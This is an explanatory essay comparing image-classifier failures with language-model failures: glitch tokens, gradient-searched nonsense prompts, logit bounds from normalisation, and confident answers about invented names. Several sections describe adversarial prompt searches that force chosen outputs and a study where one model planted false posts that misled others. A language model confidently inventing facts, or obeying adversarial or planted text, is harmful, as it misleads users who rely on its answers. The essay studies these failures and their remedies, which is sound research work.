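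The evidence for the leading commercial models is weaker. OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT within nine days of the original post, though odd behaviour persisted in other GPT-3 models. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. For Claude Opus 5, they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, which reports strange replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash and attributes them to Claude continuing the message as if it were an unfinished text. Given that explanation and the ordinary wording, this is probably not a glitch token. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes. A convincing test would identify a single token that fails and show that the same text works when split into different tokens, as Tang and colleagues did for the open-weight models.

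## Where the language-model failures match the classifier failures and where they differ

An image classifier produces one probability distribution per image, while a language model produces one for every token it writes. "Confidence" in a language model can mean three things. Next-token probability is how likely the model is to write a particular token at a given point. Answer probability is the chance that the whole answer is correct, which someone has to estimate. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "I'm 90% sure". A classifier's softmax output has to serve as both the probability of a label and the estimated chance that the label is correct, because each label is a complete answer.

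### A probable sentence can be false

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else. Suppose such an answer has 12 tokens. The token that starts the actor's name has a probability of 40%, and the other eleven, which restate the question or complete the name, each have a probability of 99%. The geometric mean is then 92% per token, although the model assigned a 60% probability to other tokens at the point that determines whether the answer is correct. The name could still be wrong even if its first token had a probability of 99%.

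Averages of this kind separated right answers from wrong ones poorly in Kazei's tests. The geometric mean was about 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers and 0.86 for its incorrect ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Its five most probable false answers had means of about 0.95. Refusals also consisted of high-probability text. A model can therefore assign next-token probabilities close to 100% to a statement that it does not know the answer, so high confidence in the wording can accompany low stated confidence in any answer.

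Next-token probability can be near 100% even when no outcome is that likely. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin. It answered "heads" all ten times, with an average probability that rounds to 100%, or 99.9% when the prompt called the coin fair. Asked to roll a die, it always answered "4", with a probability of 96%, or 92% for a fair die. Both answers are valid results. The probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each word, not how likely a coin or die is to land that way.

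Answer probability is harder to obtain because many different sentences can express the same answer. One approach, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives an example in which five samples for a multiple-choice question were D, A, B, D and C. The groups have shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, so the entropy is 1.92 bits. With five samples, it can range from zero, when all the answers agree, to 2.32 bits.

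Mudgal also reports that the entropy of the individual tokens was 0.000 bits in this example. That is hard to believe, because the five samples contained four different letters, which would almost never happen if the model gave "D" a probability above 99.9%. The recorded value probably does not describe the choice of letter, so the example is poor evidence that next-token probabilities miss this kind of uncertainty. Semantic entropy can also miss errors. Gemma3-1B gave consistent but incorrect answers, so its semantic entropy stayed close to zero.

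### Why the ReLU theorem does not carry over

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as an input grows without limit in almost any direction. Nobody can type such an input into a language model, because the model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table and users can't scale the embeddings up. Prompt length is also limited, so the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite.

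The design of the last layers also limits the logits. According to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, virtually all widely used language models normalise the final hidden vector before they calculate the logits. The simplest common version divides a vector x with d entries by the root mean square of those entries:

h = x / √( (1/d) Σ_i x_i² )

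The squared entries of h now average 1, so h has length √d however long x was. (Real models add a tiny constant under the root, which can only make h slightly shorter.) The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ_i and computes the logit of token k with row w_k of the output matrix. The gap between the logits of two tokens is

z_j − z_k = Σ_i γ_i (w_ji − w_ki) h_i

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Therefore

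|z_j − z_k| ≤ √d · ‖γ ⊙ (w_j − w_k)‖

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Everything on the right is fixed once training ends, so no prompt can push the gap beyond it. Some models also add a constant vector after the scaling, which changes each gap by another fixed amount.

This bound still leaves room for extreme confidence. If one token leads all the others in a vocabulary of 128,000 by the same gap g, its probability is

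1 / (1 + 127,999 · exp(−g))

A logit gap of 16.4 is enough to give the top token a probability of 99%. With d = 4,096, √d is 64, so if the scaled rows of two tokens differ by a vector of length 1, the bound allows a gap of up to 64. At that gap, the formula gives all the other tokens a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³. A single hidden vector may not be able to produce the maximum gap between the top token and every other token at once, since that depends on how the rows are arranged, but GPT-4.1's coin flips show that models do get very close to 100%.

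A ReLU classifier inevitably becomes highly confident far enough from the data. A language model with a final normalisation can also become highly confident, but it does not have to, and the bound does not imply that confidence will rise or fall as text becomes stranger.

The closest theoretical counterpart to the ReLU result is for networks that predict a number. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. They also proved that without one, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. In their small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend from the edge of the data when tested beyond it, while the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off.

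Their proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, and it averages over random starting weights. The bound depends on the training, because they also show that someone could choose weights that fit the data equally well but have no such bound. The limit on a language model's logit gaps holds for any fixed weights when the normalisation comes just before the output matrix. Neither result implies low confidence, because an output can level off at a high value.

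Normalisation also gives a model a way to lower its confidence without changing its top choice. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that units earlier researchers had named entropy neurons write to directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. Such a unit has little direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens the hidden vector, so normalisation shrinks the vector's other components.

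Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 5, so normalisation shrinks the part that affects the logits, and every logit gap, to three-fifths of its former size. In the example with 128,000 tokens, the top token's lead falls from 16.4 to 9.8 and its probability from 99% to about 12%. When Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on repeated passages and kept one such neuron from rising above its usual activity, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. They measured this on ordinary text, so it is unknown how strongly these neurons respond to gibberish.

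### What models predict after meaningless text

A classifier shown static should give every class the same probability. A language model with no usable context should instead give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, because some tokens are much more common than others. Stolfo and colleagues found that the predictions of Pythia-410M, a small model with public training data, tended to move towards these frequencies as the model became more uncertain.

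Token frequencies are far from uniform. As a rough model, suppose the most common token is twice as likely as the second, three times as likely as the third, and so on through a vocabulary of 150,000. The entropy is then about 8.2 in natural units, about the same as for a uniform choice among 3,700 tokens. A model's predictions could therefore be as uncertain as its training data justify and still be far from uniform.

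Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, tried to measure how far. His score for a prediction with entropy H over V tokens is

ED = 1 − H / log V

which is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 for complete certainty. He gave models empty strings, random characters, nonsense syllables and similar prompts, let them write about 500 tokens each time and averaged the score over all positions. Three transformers with 27 to 70 billion parameters scored about 0.30 on these prompts and 0.34 on ordinary ones. He concluded that most of the concentration comes from the weights rather than the prompt.

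The scores for ordinary text are implausible. Qwen-2.5-32B's score of 0.333 corresponds to a uniform choice among about 2,900 tokens, and a model that was typically so uncertain could not write coherent sentences. At face value, these transformers were about as unsure after nonsense as they should be, since the rough model of token frequencies scores 0.31.

Within each piece of text, the transformers' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.47 for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.34. Scores reach that maximum only if every one is exactly 0 or 1, so most positions must have been recorded as either almost uniform or almost certain. Temperature hardly changes either kind of distribution, which would also explain why it had so little effect. A fault in recording the probabilities seems more likely than a model that alternates between certainty and random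 choice, so the transformer figures are not reliable evidence of how the models behave on nonsense.

Hryszko's figures for Mamba2-2.7B, which has a different design, are more believable. Its scores correspond to a choice among roughly 36 equally likely tokens on ordinary prompts and 150 after nonsense syllables. The rough model of token frequencies would give about 1,900 for Mamba2's smaller vocabulary. Mamba2 was less confident after nonsense, but still much more confident than token frequencies alone would justify.

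Even this comparison is loose, because nearly all the predictions followed text that Mamba2 had just written. A model that starts repeating a phrase can be rightly confident about the next token, even if the phrase is meaningless. Recording only the first prediction after each nonsense string and comparing it with the token frequencies in the training data would avoid this problem.

### Answers about things that do not exist

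A question about an invented disease or conference can be grammatical and easy to read, but the only correct answer is that the thing does not seem to exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones, including "entermolecule chemistry" and "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a 2.3-trillion-token text collection. They then asked 21 models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose, though not every model received every name. Another model judged whether each reply declined to answer.

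The table shows how often four of the models failed to decline on a set of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

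GPT-OSS-20B rarely accepted that invented terms existed when asked directly, but it supplied a place of discovery for nearly three-quarters of them. The wording of the question therefore strongly affects whether a model treats an invented term as real. A low acceptance rate on the direct question doesn't prove knowledge, because a model that denied the existence of every obscure term would do equally well.

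Some answers about meaning may be more reasonable than the scoring allows. A reader asked about "levamisole dermatitis" could work out from its parts that it would be a skin inflammation caused by a drug. Answers that give dates and places are better evidence of invention because a name rarely implies them. Jung and Gonen counted answers rather than measuring probabilities, so their results show that models commit to false answers but not how confident the models are.

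Models responded to invented names much as they did to real but rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, how often models declined to answer about invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with how often they declined for rare names, and 0.322 with how often they declined for common names. Larger models did not always do better. When asked about the place of an invented event, work or location, Qwen3-14B failed to decline 16% of the time and Qwen3-32B 43%.

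Whether a model declines a question also depends on more than whether it has the answer. In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. When he pushed the model's internal state in one direction, most wrong answers began like refusals, but only about a third became complete refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers and left the correct answers intact. In this small model at least, the tendency to answer is partly separate from the stored facts.

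The newest models that Jung and Gonen tested date from 2025, and there is little direct evidence about later ones. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports how often models recommended a nonexistent entity when one model had been told to write a false post about it. The rate was 15.3% for Claude Opus 5, 35.5% for GPT-5.5 and 75.8% for Qwen3-32B. Letting the models search again lowered these rates by only two to five percentage points. Relying on a planted source is a different failure from inventing a fact, so these figures do not show how often current models make things up unprompted.

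Recent models also differ widely in how often they refuse. In a test for invented software packages, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports refusal rates from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. Counts of invented answers are hard to compare without refusal rates, because a model can invent less by answering fewer questions.

### The failures side by side

The table compares the failures by how people find them, what makes the input unfamiliar, and how the models respond. Invented names have their own row because questions about them use ordinary wording but have no answer.

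| Input | How people find it | What is unfamiliar | Is the output confident? | Does it transfer between models? | What reduces the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-perturbation example | Search starting from a real image | A faint pattern added to ordinary content | Often near 100%, depending on where the attack stops | Often, though some examples fool only one network | Adversarial training, mostly within its budget |
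| Rubbish example | Search, random noise, or removal of content | Nearly the whole input | Near 100% after a search; varies widely on random noise | Partly, and less often at extreme confidence | Training to be unsure on noise or foreign images, including worst-case versions |
| Nonsense prompt | Repeated token replacements guided by gradients | The combination of tokens | Moderate in one test, at about 55% per target token | Yes for strings that encode a readable text; unclear for those that force one exact sentence | Changing even one token often breaks it |
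| Glitch token | Inspection of the vocabulary, then tests such as repeating the token | One poorly trained embedding | Usually uncertain, occasionally near 100% | Mainly between models that share a tokenizer, often with different wrong answers | Replacing it with well-trained tokens that spell the same text |
| Invented name | Recombination of parts of real names | The thing named, not the words | Often a definite answer, but probabilities unmeasured | The same names mislead many models, at very different rates | Web search; training that encourages refusal |

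The entries on confidence are not directly comparable. A classifier's 99% is the probability of one complete label, whereas a language model's 55% applies to each token in a sentence. At 55% per token, the exact wording of a ten-token sentence has a probability of about 0.25%, though other wordings could have the same meaning.

### Which failures share a cause

Small-perturbation examples and rubbish images found by a search are the most likely to share a cause. In both, many small changes add up along a direction that raises one logit, and ordinary training never penalises the result. With a single gradient step, Goodfellow and colleagues could make a network mislabel a digit or classify noise as a chosen class. The two failures still need different remedies, because training corrects a network mainly on the kinds of input included in the training data. Networks trained with Outlier Exposure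 remain vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations of foreign images, and an adversarially trained network still assigned the same labels to Borji's unrecognisable images.

Classifiers and language models can be confident on random noise for partly different reasons. Logits in a ReLU classifier tend to grow with the size of the pixel values, so very bright or high-contrast noise can produce large gaps between logits without being carefully aligned with the network's weights. A language model's fixed embeddings and final normalisation remove this effect. If the model is confident after random characters, its confidence must come from the direction of its hidden vector.

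Nonsense prompts are found by much the same kind of search as adversarial images, but the two may have different causes. Unlike an altered photograph, a string of unrelated fragments has no original content for the model to get wrong. Nonsense prompts are more like the predictive but fragile image features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Both those features and the unreadable strings that Duan and colleagues studied contain real information that models use and people overlook, and even models that were not used in the search could use the meaning in the strings.

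Prompts that force one exact sentence may be closer to what Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, which depend on one network's particular weights. Both are fragile. Changing one token broke most of these prompts, and mild changes such as flips and crops undid most of the image bugs. The parallel is suggestive at best, because a prompt failed if the reply differed from its target by even one word, while an image only had to keep its label. It is also unknown how often these particular prompts transfer to other models.

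Invented names more closely match the classifier failure in which a network that knows only cats and dogs is shown an airplane. The network can process such an input normally, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to withhold an answer. Jung and Gonen likewise cite work that traces invented facts to training that encourages models to answer even when unsure. The main difference is that the classifier has to choose between cat and dog, whereas a language model can write that it has never heard of something.

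The remedies and their side effects are also similar. According to Kazei, the later training of Llama 3 included refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, which resembles Outlier Exposure. Of the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest overall rate of invented answers, at 7.3%. But it also declined to answer about real things more often, much as worst-case training on foreign images can lower a classifier's confidence on familiar ones. The training cannot fully account for these results, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model explained 51% of invented terms, compared with 26% for the smaller one.

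Results for a more recent fine-tuning method, Recall Rewrite, are similarly ambiguous. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested it on questions about invented concepts and questions with false premises. Models trained with it identified substantially more of the unanswerable questions than models trained with the other methods. They also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse.

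Glitch tokens resemble rubbish examples because both seem meaningless and can produce strange outputs, although the causes differ. A rubbish image passes through weights that training has adjusted many times, but in a combination that training did not cover. A glitch token has a poorly trained embedding, which can make a model fail on a sensible question. Writing the same text with other tokens can be enough to correct the answer.

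A closer counterpart in image classifiers is a pixel that is zero in every training image, as some pixels near the edges of MNIST digits are. In a fully connected network, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, so a weight attached to an always-zero pixel gets no correction from the training examples. The same is true of the embedding of a token missing from the training data. If someone draws on that pixel, the network uses the untrained weight. Convolutional networks mostly avoid this problem because they apply the same weights at every position.

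Invented names and glitch tokens are both rare in training data, but they have little else in common. A language model can read and copy the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human" because the name consists of familiar tokens. Splitting it into different tokens would not help, since the missing information is whether such a conference exists.
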